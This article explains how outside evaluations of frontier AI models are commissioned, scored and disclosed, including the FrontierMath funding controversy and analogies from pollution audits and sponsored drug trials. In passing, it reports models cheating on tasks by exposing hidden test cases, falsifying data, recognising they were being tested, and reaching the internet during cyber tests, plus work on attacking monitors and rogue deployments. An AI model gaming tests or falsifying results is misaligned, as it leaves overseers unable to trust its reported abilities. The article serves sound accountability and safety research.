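# Provenance and disclosure of third-party evaluations of frontier AI systems

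## How an outside test of an AI model is commissioned, run and reported

A third-party evaluation is a test of an AI model carried out wholly or partly by an organization other than the developer, the company that trains the model. The evaluator may be a firm, a nonprofit or a government institute. Most of these tests examine frontier models, the most capable of their day, to find out whether a model could do serious harm or help a person do it: break into computer networks, give useful advice on biological weapons, deceive its supervisors, or carry out AI research with little human help. Developers cite the results when they decide whether to release a model and in the safety reports they publish with it.

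Developers test their own models, but the public wants a tester with less at stake. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop, quotes Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, complaining that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Developers have their own reasons for wanting outside tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessment as a protection against self-confirmation, and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, adds that outsiders can supply expertise a company lacks, for instance in classified fields. Governments want to understand the technology before they regulate it. When the UK government set up its own testing institute, it argued that developers' safety research followed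 no common standard, and that only governments had the sensitive knowledge needed to test for threats to national security.

An outside test does not certify that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, called the science of evaluation too new to give confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

### Who the evaluators are

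Some evaluators are commercial firms. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that Dan Lahav founded in 2023, tests models mainly for their ability to hack. The Indian Express reports that it has roughly 45 staff and about $80 million in venture capital. In 2026, Irregular's misconfigured tests let models from several developers reach the real internet.

Nonprofits rely largely on donations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how much AI agents, models that act on a computer over many steps, can do without human help. It also studies whether developers could lose control of their agents. Redwood Research works on ways to control AI systems even when they act against their operators. According to METR's *Updates*, a Redwood employee and a METR employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and METR published the work in October 2026. Transluce builds tools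 for examining how AI models behave, including software for searching long records of what they did. Apollo Research, a specialist evaluator, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests AI models for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous behaviour and weak safeguards. Developers submit to its tests voluntarily, though the UK's AI minister has declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI also works with Anthropic and OpenAI on security, both to inform governments and to strengthen the companies' systems, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

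The three kinds of body are linked through funding and joint work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is among METR's funders, and *Updates on AISI's work* includes a study that AISI carried out with Irregular. An evaluator's legal form is therefore a poor guide to how much it depends on others.

### From commission to scoring

An evaluation usually begins with a request from the developer, which makes it a commissioned evaluation whether or not anyone is paid. Otherwise, the evaluator acts alone. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model reports since 2023 and marks each "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Twelve are partnerships. The other three cover models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which trains the Qwen models. Anyone could download these models, so METR did not need permission to test them.

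At this point the two sides also agree on what the evaluator will do. Third-party assessment can include work other than running a model through a test and counting its successes. For gpt-oss, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to criticise the method and results. It adopted some of their recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others. In other cases, OpenAI has asked subject experts to try a model on their own problems and fill in a survey.

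The time available limits what an evaluator can find. In 2024 AISI described three tiers of testing. The first consisted of automated tests, which took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. The second included manual work and took one to two weeks. The third took several weeks and involved extensive work by human experts. A worrying result in one tier was to trigger the next.

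OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as a fee or as free use of its models, and payment does not depend on the result. Some assessors decline. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it uses large numbers of free tokens, the fragments of text that developers count to measure and bill the use of a model.

The developer next gives the evaluator access to a particular version of the model. An evaluator working before release may receive an early checkpoint, which is a version saved during training. It may also receive a version with fewer safeguards, the filters and trained refusals that stop ordinary users from getting dangerous help. OpenAI (2026) explained in a post on outside cyber evaluations that safeguards are deliberately lowered for some tests to measure what the model can do without them. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026)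 had access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), a guide to OpenAI's recommended set-up, and written answers to questions about risk. Some developers now also host embedded evaluators, who are outside staff with access close to an employee's.

Outsiders can see little of this process while it happens. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes a policy under which only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and when.

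Once the evaluator has access to the model, it builds the test environment, which consists of the computers, network, tools and instructions the model works with. Cyber tests often use a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the evaluator hides a piece of text on a target machine and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Irregular typically tells the model that it is in a safe environment, often one cut off from the internet, and that it should do whatever is necessary to reach its goal.

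The set-up includes the harness, the software that passes the model its instructions, connects it to tools and keeps track of what it has done. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 performed better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness condensed the earlier part of a long session, which kept the relevant facts in the model's view. A harness without that feature would have made the same model look weaker. A broken environment can also distort results, since a missing file may make a task impossible and a stray answer file may make it trivial.

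A run is one attempt by the model at one task. Models can behave differently each time, so evaluators repeat the attempt. Each run has a budget of tokens, time or tries, which affects the result. The same playbook cites an AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A score from such a test measures the model's performance at that budget and is weak evidence of the best it can do.

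The log is the stored record of what the model received, produced and did during a run, and it often matters more than the score. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think that a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, which is all the score would have shown. In the reasoning traces, Apollo found clear signs in 52% of the samples that the model recognised a test of its alignment, and none in the comparison samples.

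Evaluators turn the logs into numerical scores. A program may check for the hidden flag, a human expert may mark an answer, or a second AI model may grade it against a list of required points. Scoring is harder when a model gets the right answer by illegitimate means. During METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed a task's secret test cases, and in another task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calls this cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

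How an evaluator counts runs in which the model cheated can decide the result. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. With the same runs, discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It instead based its judgement that the model was not far beyond its rivals on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

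### From the developer's review to correction

The developer usually sees the text before publication. OpenAI reviews and approves outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR notes that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. The two organizations had an informal understanding that the review covered only confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. METR also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

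The result then appears in the developer's system card, in a separate report by the evaluator, or in both. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, describes the tests that preceded the model's release. Evaluators' own reports include METR's post and AISI's account of GPT-5.5's cyber abilities. A system card and an evaluator's report can differ in length and emphasis even when they describe the same runs, because the developer writes the system card and often only summarizes the outside work.

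Reports can be revised after publication. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a changelog of later revisions. METR (2026) went further with its review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, publishing both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them.

### One invented result

Suppose a system card contains the sentence "the model finished the task in 3 of 10 runs", where the task was to break into a simulated company network. Even if the test went well, ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. By the standard exact calculation, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. And even if the true rate were 30%, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

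A reader will first want to know who ran the test. "Third-party" might mean that an outside firm built the network and watched all ten runs, or that the developer did both and the firm read a summary afterwards.

The model version matters because training may have continued after the test. If the evaluator had a checkpoint from a month before release, the released model might finish the task in six runs out of ten, or in one. It also matters whether safeguards were on. If they were off, the three successes indicate what the model can do, but the public version might refuse all ten requests. If they were on, five of the seven failures might be refusals, and the score could greatly understate the model's underlying ability.

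Discarding runs can change the reported score substantially. Suppose an evaluator made fourteen runs and discarded four because the model had found the answer through a fault in the environment. If three of the remaining ten runs succeeded, the score is 30%. Counting the discarded runs as failures gives 3 of 14, about 21%, and counting them as successes gives 7 of 14, or 50%. Each choice has some justification, but a reader who sees only "3 of 10" cannot know that the evaluator made one.

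The last question is who could edit the text. The evaluator's draft may have said that in two of the three successful runs, the instructions already contained a password for the network. Deleting that clause would leave every remaining number true but make the result look much more alarming. An edit could just as easily make a result look milder.

### Correct, disclosed, checkable

These details bear on three separate questions, which people often confuse. The first is whether the result is correct, meaning that this model, in this set-up, finishes the task about three times in ten. The second is whether the result's origin is disclosed, so that a reader can learn who ran the test, who paid for it, and who had a say over the text. The third is whether anyone outside can check that disclosure.

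Whether a result is correct does not depend on whether its origin was disclosed. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol is unusually open about the versions METR tested, the non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's power over publication, but this openness does not make the time horizon any less uncertain. If the invented system card had left out the evaluator's name and a fee, the model would still have finished the task in three runs. Readers would have fair reason to be suspicious of the omission, since they could not allow for the interests of whoever chose the task or threw out runs. But someone would have to check the logs or rerun the test to show that the number was wrong.

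Advice on reporting tends to focus on correctness. OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to state the claim under test, what the tasks contain, the system tested, the budget, the methods used to draw out the system's best performance, and the checks on validity. A report could include all of this without disclosing who paid for it or who approved the text.

An evaluator's disclosures can be hard to check. METR's statement that OpenAI's review changed no conclusion may well be true, but an outsider could confirm it only by comparing the drafts, which METR has not published. For METR's review of the Anthropic risk report, however, anyone can compare the original with the update. Checking the numerical results can mean repeating the test. The Frontier Model Forum says this may require a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which are often difficult to obtain.

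## Tests whose runner or funder was not disclosed

A published result may omit the evaluator's name, the funder's name, or a clear account of what a named evaluator did. If the evaluator is unnamed, readers cannot check its record or ask it questions. They also cannot allow for the interests of an undisclosed funder, and may not realise that there was one. Readers are more likely to overlook vagueness about a named evaluator's role. The firm may have designed, run or scored the test, or only advised on it, and its reputation adds the same credibility to the result in each case.

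OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models it released in 2025, describes a test by unnamed evaluators. The company asked "external red teamers", people who try to provoke a model into unsafe behaviour, to hold conversations that included images. They saw unlabelled answers from older models and near-final versions of the two new ones side by side, and picked the least safe. Hiding the models' names kept the testers from favouring one model over another. But OpenAI does not say who the testers were or how many took part, so its finding that o3 and o4-mini seemed safer than the older o1 could rest on a few volunteers or on a large panel of specialists.

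When the missing name is the funder's, readers may not notice any gap. This happened with a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath.

### How OpenAI's part in FrontierMath became public

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath as a set of original problems, most of which would take a specialist hours to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. Epoch kept them unpublished because a model trained on the answers could repeat them without solving anything. Many people took this to mean that no AI company could see the problems.

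On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3 and claimed a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. A few hours earlier, Epoch had posted the fifth version of its paper on the benchmark. The first four versions had not mentioned OpenAI, but the fifth thanked the company "for their support in creating the benchmark". *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the change in January 2025. One reader objected that "support" could mean many things besides money. The objection was fair, because the acknowledgement did not say what kind of support OpenAI had given.

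Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then supplied the details. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50, still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it could not pass the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI could therefore measure its unreleased models on FrontierMath whenever it liked, while its competitors could not. (The investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot.)

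The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company in public. Epoch asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before it presented o3. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, replying to the LessWrong post, wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing either the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data. According to Epoch's formal statement, however, the agreement allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts of the funding could be true if Epoch could say "an AI company" but not "OpenAI". The accounts of access are harder to reconcile, because in its formal statement Epoch describes access as something it had failed to clarify, and only the contract could settle the question. On either account, Epoch could have told its contributors more than it did.

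The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements and been told not to email the problems or work on them in shared online editors. Besiroglu said that Epoch had told some of them, but not systematically, that an AI lab was paying, and had never named the lab. The post drew complaints that would hold even if every published score were correct. Commenters, at least one of them a contributor, said that some contributors would have refused to help an AI company improve its models, and that others probably thought they were building a warning system for dangerous capabilities. The post's author added that people often accept lower pay from a charity than they would from OpenAI.

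### What the secrecy implies about the scores

Some suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. Besiroglu said that the two organizations had a verbal agreement against this. Several commenters wanted it in writing, but a contributor doubted that a written promise would help much, since outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept it.

A developer can also benefit from a benchmark without training on it. It might try twenty variants of a training method on small models and keep whichever scores best. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong discussion, raises the possibility that OpenAI could have used the problems to check a process reward model, a second model that grades the individual steps of a solution. In both cases the final model is never trained on the answers, but the developer has fitted its methods to the benchmark, so the score will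 tend to overstate the model's performance on new problems.

OpenAI's Nat McAleese also denied this broader use, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". One commenter found the denial plausible because OpenAI could have had the problems for only a few months before it announced o3, though that argument does not apply to later models.

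Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he personally believed the o3 score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. He said Epoch was still preparing those problems, but Besiroglu had written as though the held-out set already existed. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the messaging "muddled" and pointed out that OpenAI would also own the statements of the held-out problems.

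In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. OpenAI had claimed 25% in December, but the two tests differed in more than who ran them. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch noted that the problem set had grown from 180 problems in November to 290 in February. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December model on its own benchmark, said every released version of o3 was smaller than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's original claim was dishonest, but it can't confirm the claim either, because the December model was not the one released to the public.

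Later models allow a better comparison. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports which parts of the benchmark OpenAI can see. In Tiers 1–3, the main set, it has all 290 problems and the solutions to 237. In Tier 4, a harder set of 48, it has 28 problems with their solutions and neither for the other 20. If access had helped much, OpenAI's models should do better where the company has the solutions. Epoch published the scores of GPT-5.4 Pro separately for each part:

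| Problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score where Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, and the Tier 4 difference is the opposite of what one would expect if the suspicion were correct. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, shows the same pattern. Five of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved at least once were held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

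These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate advantage. For Tiers 1–3, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about −5 to +25 percentage points. The 53 held-out problems may also be harder or easier than the rest. And since OpenAI has their statements, it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them, though nobody has produced evidence that it did. The Tier 4 problems are better protected. Even there, testing a model through OpenAI's own service means sending it the problems, and Epoch has to trust the company not to collect them. (All these scores predate June 2026, when Epoch corrected errors in many of the problems.)

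The case is therefore strong evidence of a conflict of interest that Epoch and OpenAI hid from readers and many contributors, but weak evidence about o3's ability in either direction. Readers in December 2024 did not know about OpenAI's access, so they could not discount the 25% score for it.

### What Epoch changed

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. Its own pages now disclose them to varying degrees. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* states that OpenAI supports the project, which is hardly more informative than the acknowledgement of December 2024. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* is much better, since it mentions both OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to part of the benchmark, and links to a statement on conflicts of interest.

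Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its work with OpenAI, including the development of FrontierMath and, in 2026, an audit of the FrontierMath data and a tool for verifying answers to open problems. It also lists evaluations connected with Google DeepMind and xAI and a small pilot for Anthropic. Epoch gives dollar amounts for nearly all its large donations but none for its work with companies, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. The list therefore shows that OpenAI has repeatedly been a client, but not how much of Epoch's income it provided. A LessWrong commenter used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The upper figure is probably too high, because the estimate assumed about a thousand problems, more than three times the number OpenAI commissioned. For comparison, Epoch's main donor, Coefficient Giving, gave it about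 $4.1 million in April 2024.

### Named evaluators in system cards

OpenAI's system cards name many of the outside bodies that test its models, but give less detail about what each one did. The table covers outside tests in the card for o3 and o4-mini and in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its last two columns describe only the passage where OpenAI presents each test.

| Model | Evaluator | Task | Who carried out the runs | Payment stated | Evaluator's full report cited |
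|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, o4-mini | METR | Work without human help | METR | No | Yes |
| o3, o4-mini | Apollo Research | Scheming and deception | Apollo | No | No |
| o3, o4-mini | Pattern Labs (now Irregular) | 36 hacking challenges | Apparently Pattern Labs | No | No |
| o3, o4-mini | US AI Safety Institute | Cyber and biological abilities | The institute | No | No |
| o3, o4-mini | UK AISI | Cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous abilities; safeguards | The institute | No | No |
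| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages | Unclear | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Attacks on forbidden targets; sabotage of safety research | UK AISI | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Apollo | No | No |

From these passages a reader cannot tell whether Apollo, Gray Swan or Pattern Labs accepted the compensation that OpenAI offers its assessors.

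Pattern Labs is the former name of Irregular, so searching these results for "Irregular" will miss its work. OpenAI introduced it as "an AI Security organization that addresses and mitigates frontier cybersecurity risks", without saying that it is a business. In Pattern Labs' tests, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would be of only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI does not say who wrote the challenges, how many runs the average success rates are based on, or whose computers the model worked on. OpenAI's website dates the system card 1 March 2024, which is unreliable because it is more than nine months before the company announced o3.

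By 2026 OpenAI had become clearer about Irregular's role, at least when something went wrong. In its post on models that reached the internet during outside tests, OpenAI called the firm one of its "external cybersecurity testing partners" and stated that the firm was running those tests. Irregular also publishes its own accounts, which readers can compare with the developer's. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

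The GPT-6 Astra card does not make clear who ran the Gray Swan evaluations. OpenAI writes that "we" ran them in collaboration with Gray Swan, then in the next sentence that Gray Swan evaluated the model. The attacks came from a collection that Gray Swan had assembled. With 15 attempts per scenario, they succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an outside measurement if Gray Swan ran the attacks and counted the successes. If OpenAI did so, it is an internal test using Gray Swan's attacks, and Gray Swan may be unable to confirm the figure.

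OpenAI disclosed enough detail about Apollo's testing of Astra to keep readers from drawing a stronger conclusion than Apollo did. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the whole test lasted three days, and Apollo had fast access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of them. Astra also wrote in many samples that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

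OpenAI's o3 card names the American and British government institutes as testers and lists the subjects they were to test, but its section on outside assessments reports no findings from either. Readers may be reassured that two governments had access to the models, without knowing whether they found anything.

Other developers' reporting is also incomplete. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, published *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which compares the card for these two Claude models with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, because they depend on internal software, large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable to the public. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but credited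 Anthropic with telling readers more than the other two about comparisons with rival models and about test material that had leaked into training. Simula's published summary gives judgements about reporting practice but no count of how many outside tests named their runner or funder, so it does not show how common those omissions are.

### When there is reason to withhold a name

An organization that tests an unreleased model with its safeguards lowered has access to something that criminals and foreign intelligence services would like to steal, and naming the organization during the work would help them find it. METR's secrecy about its current tests reduces the same risk. Most of the danger has passed once the model is public and the evaluator's special access has ended, so security normally justifies a delay in naming an evaluator and only occasionally justifies never naming it.

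Hazardous subject matter can justify withholding an evaluator's name for longer. If a virologist known for work on one family of viruses tests whether a model could help build a weapon, her name might reveal which virus the test concerned. The developer could omit her name and still report how many experts took part, their qualifications and the kind of institution that employed them. Epoch prefers to publish its work but makes a related exception, since publication is not always possible when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

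Harassment is a risk mainly for individuals. A tester whose findings delay a popular model may face abuse or threats, and so may one who clears a model that many people fear. In most cases the employer can put its name on the result and keep the tester's name private. A consultant who works alone has no employer to name, so the developer may have to describe the consultant without naming them.

These reasons rarely apply to the funder. In a commissioned evaluation, the funder is usually the developer, whose name is already on the model. Disclosing that OpenAI paid for a test of an OpenAI model does not help a thief find the evaluator's computers, and it does not identify a virus or expose a frightened employee. But disclosing money from an intelligence agency could reveal which capability a government is worried about, and a private donor might fear harassment as much as a tester does. Even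 then, the evaluator could say what kind of funder it had and whether that funder saw the tasks, the answers or the draft report.

None of these exceptions applied to FrontierMath, because its problems were not dangerous and OpenAI was not a vulnerable donor. Epoch's statement does not explain why OpenAI wanted its role kept quiet. The company may have had a commercial motive, since news of the contract could have tipped off competitors that it was about to make a claim about mathematics. That would fit the timing of its permission to disclose, but this is a guess. Survey research might offer a better argument for keeping the problem-writers uninformed while they worked, since people who do not know the sponsor cannot slant their answers to please it. But that argument conflicts with the writers' interest in knowing whom they were working for, and it gives no reason to keep readers uninformed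 afterwards.

One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested asking organizations like Epoch whether they have an undisclosed funder, with "yes", "no" or "can't reply" as possible answers. Even this would have helped. Epoch says its contract allowed it to tell every mathematician that an AI company was paying. If it had told them, anyone who objected could have declined before writing any problems.

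## How payment and selective publication affect what a result shows

Even if readers had known in December 2024 that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, they could not have judged from that alone how far to discount the o3 score. That also depends on what the evaluator stood to lose by reporting an unfavorable result and whether the developer could have withheld it.

### Where evaluators get their money

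METR gets most of its funding from donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED; the Pew Charitable Trusts; Schmidt Sciences; and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described a looser earlier rule, under which METR was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and stayed below half of its funding.

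Barnes also listed free model access as one of METR's conflicting incentives. Several developers let METR use their models for its own research even when it is not doing evaluations for them. An offended developer could therefore slow METR's everyday work as well as refuse the next evaluation. METR also competes with these companies for staff, and Barnes wrote that fundraising limits its hiring while AI companies' pay keeps rising.

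For METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR used these to assess whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR took no fee, but this did not remove the pressure on it, because the companies still controlled access. It acknowledged that its need for good relationships with them had affected both the design of the pilot and smaller judgements. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and it tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the omissions may have been minor.

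Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it refuses separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on that company's evaluation. These rules remove any reward for a particular finding within one contract, but an evaluator may still hope to win another contract.

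Apollo has also had other funding. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,178,700 (*Apollo Research general support*), and Apollo has described a contract with AISI to develop tests for deception. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and set up a product team to build software that monitors AI agents. The team is prioritizing companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, which could include developers whose models Apollo tests. Apollo's norms, published two months before the announcement, cover grants and investments but do not mention product sales.

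Product sales should have their own rule. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Apollo does have one safeguard, a board seat (currently one of three) reserved for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

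Irregular is the most commercial of the three. Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million from a group led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and that its annual revenue had reached millions of dollars. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* does not state how much of the firm's revenue comes from these developers. Few companies train frontier models, so losing even one as a client could hurt the firm. Irregular also has an opposing commercial interest, because it sells defences against dangerous AI, and an alarming result about a model's hacking ability is good advertising for them.

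Donors have interests too. Many give because they worry about AI, so an evaluator may expect a worrying result to please them. A donor or grant officer might also own shares in a developer. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) forbids its staff to trade in companies on a restricted list, which stops them from profiting from inside knowledge but does not make them sell shares they already hold. Evaluators also need new funding when a grant ends. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for work on AI evaluation, it expected typical grants of $0.2 million to $5 million over six months to two years.

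### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on paid auditors comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to file a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper: a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether changing the incentives would make auditors report more honestly.

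Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put about half of them into a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, while the others went on hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Plants outside the reform reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
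- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks and without warning the plant. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants outside the reform, which showed how inaccurate audits were under the old system. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range. They found 59% above the limit, compared with the 7% auditors had reported.

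Across all pollutants, the colleges found 55.7% of readings within the limits, while auditors reported 84.5%. At least a third of the auditors' "compliant" readings must therefore have been wrong (28.8 of the 84.5 percentage points). Under the reform, the gap between auditors and colleges shrank by about 80%, from 28.8 percentage points to 5.4.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more pollution at the plants in the reform, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement. Average pollution at these plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, cut back.

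The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. But the pay began at every plant in the reform at the same time, so something else that changed that year could explain the jump. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that a recent back-check made auditors more careful at plants outside the reform.

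### Sponsored studies of drugs and devices

Medicine has much more data on sponsorship, though sponsorship was not randomly assigned. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of 100 other studies favoured the product, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51).

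The usual signs of a poor study did not explain this. Sponsored studies randomized and followed up patients about as well as other studies did, and were better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship produces a bias that standard quality checks miss. For instance, a company might compare its drug with a weak rival and then carry out the rest of the study flawlessly.

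This conclusion is plausible, but the comparison alone does not establish it. Companies may pay for studies of products they already have good reason to think will work, in which case some of the difference would be real. Unlike a randomised trial such as the one in Gujarat, a review of existing studies cannot rule this out.

The review also found that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results 0.83 times as often as those of other studies (0.70 to 0.98). If developers' summaries of outside tests in system cards show the same tendency, the evaluator's numbers are more trustworthy than the developer's description of them.

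### What carries over to AI

In all three fields, the party that benefits from a good result can often choose who checks for problems. That is enough reason to take the risk of bias seriously, but the size of the effect in one field doesn't predict its size in another. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and some firms in that market sold reports for less than the measurements cost. Frontier AI has only a handful of specialised evaluators, and a developer that drops one may struggle to replace its skills. These evaluators often publish under their own names, so a report that later looked foolish would damage their reputations. There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators fabricate results.

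In other ways, AI evaluation leaves more room for bias than pollution testing does. A pollution reading has a legal limit and a standard method, and another laboratory can repeat it in days. An AI test has no agreed limit for most dangers, and its result depends on the budget, the harness and how the evaluator treats cheating. An evaluator who wanted to please a client could stop the runs a little early without inventing any numbers, and that decision might look reasonable in the report.

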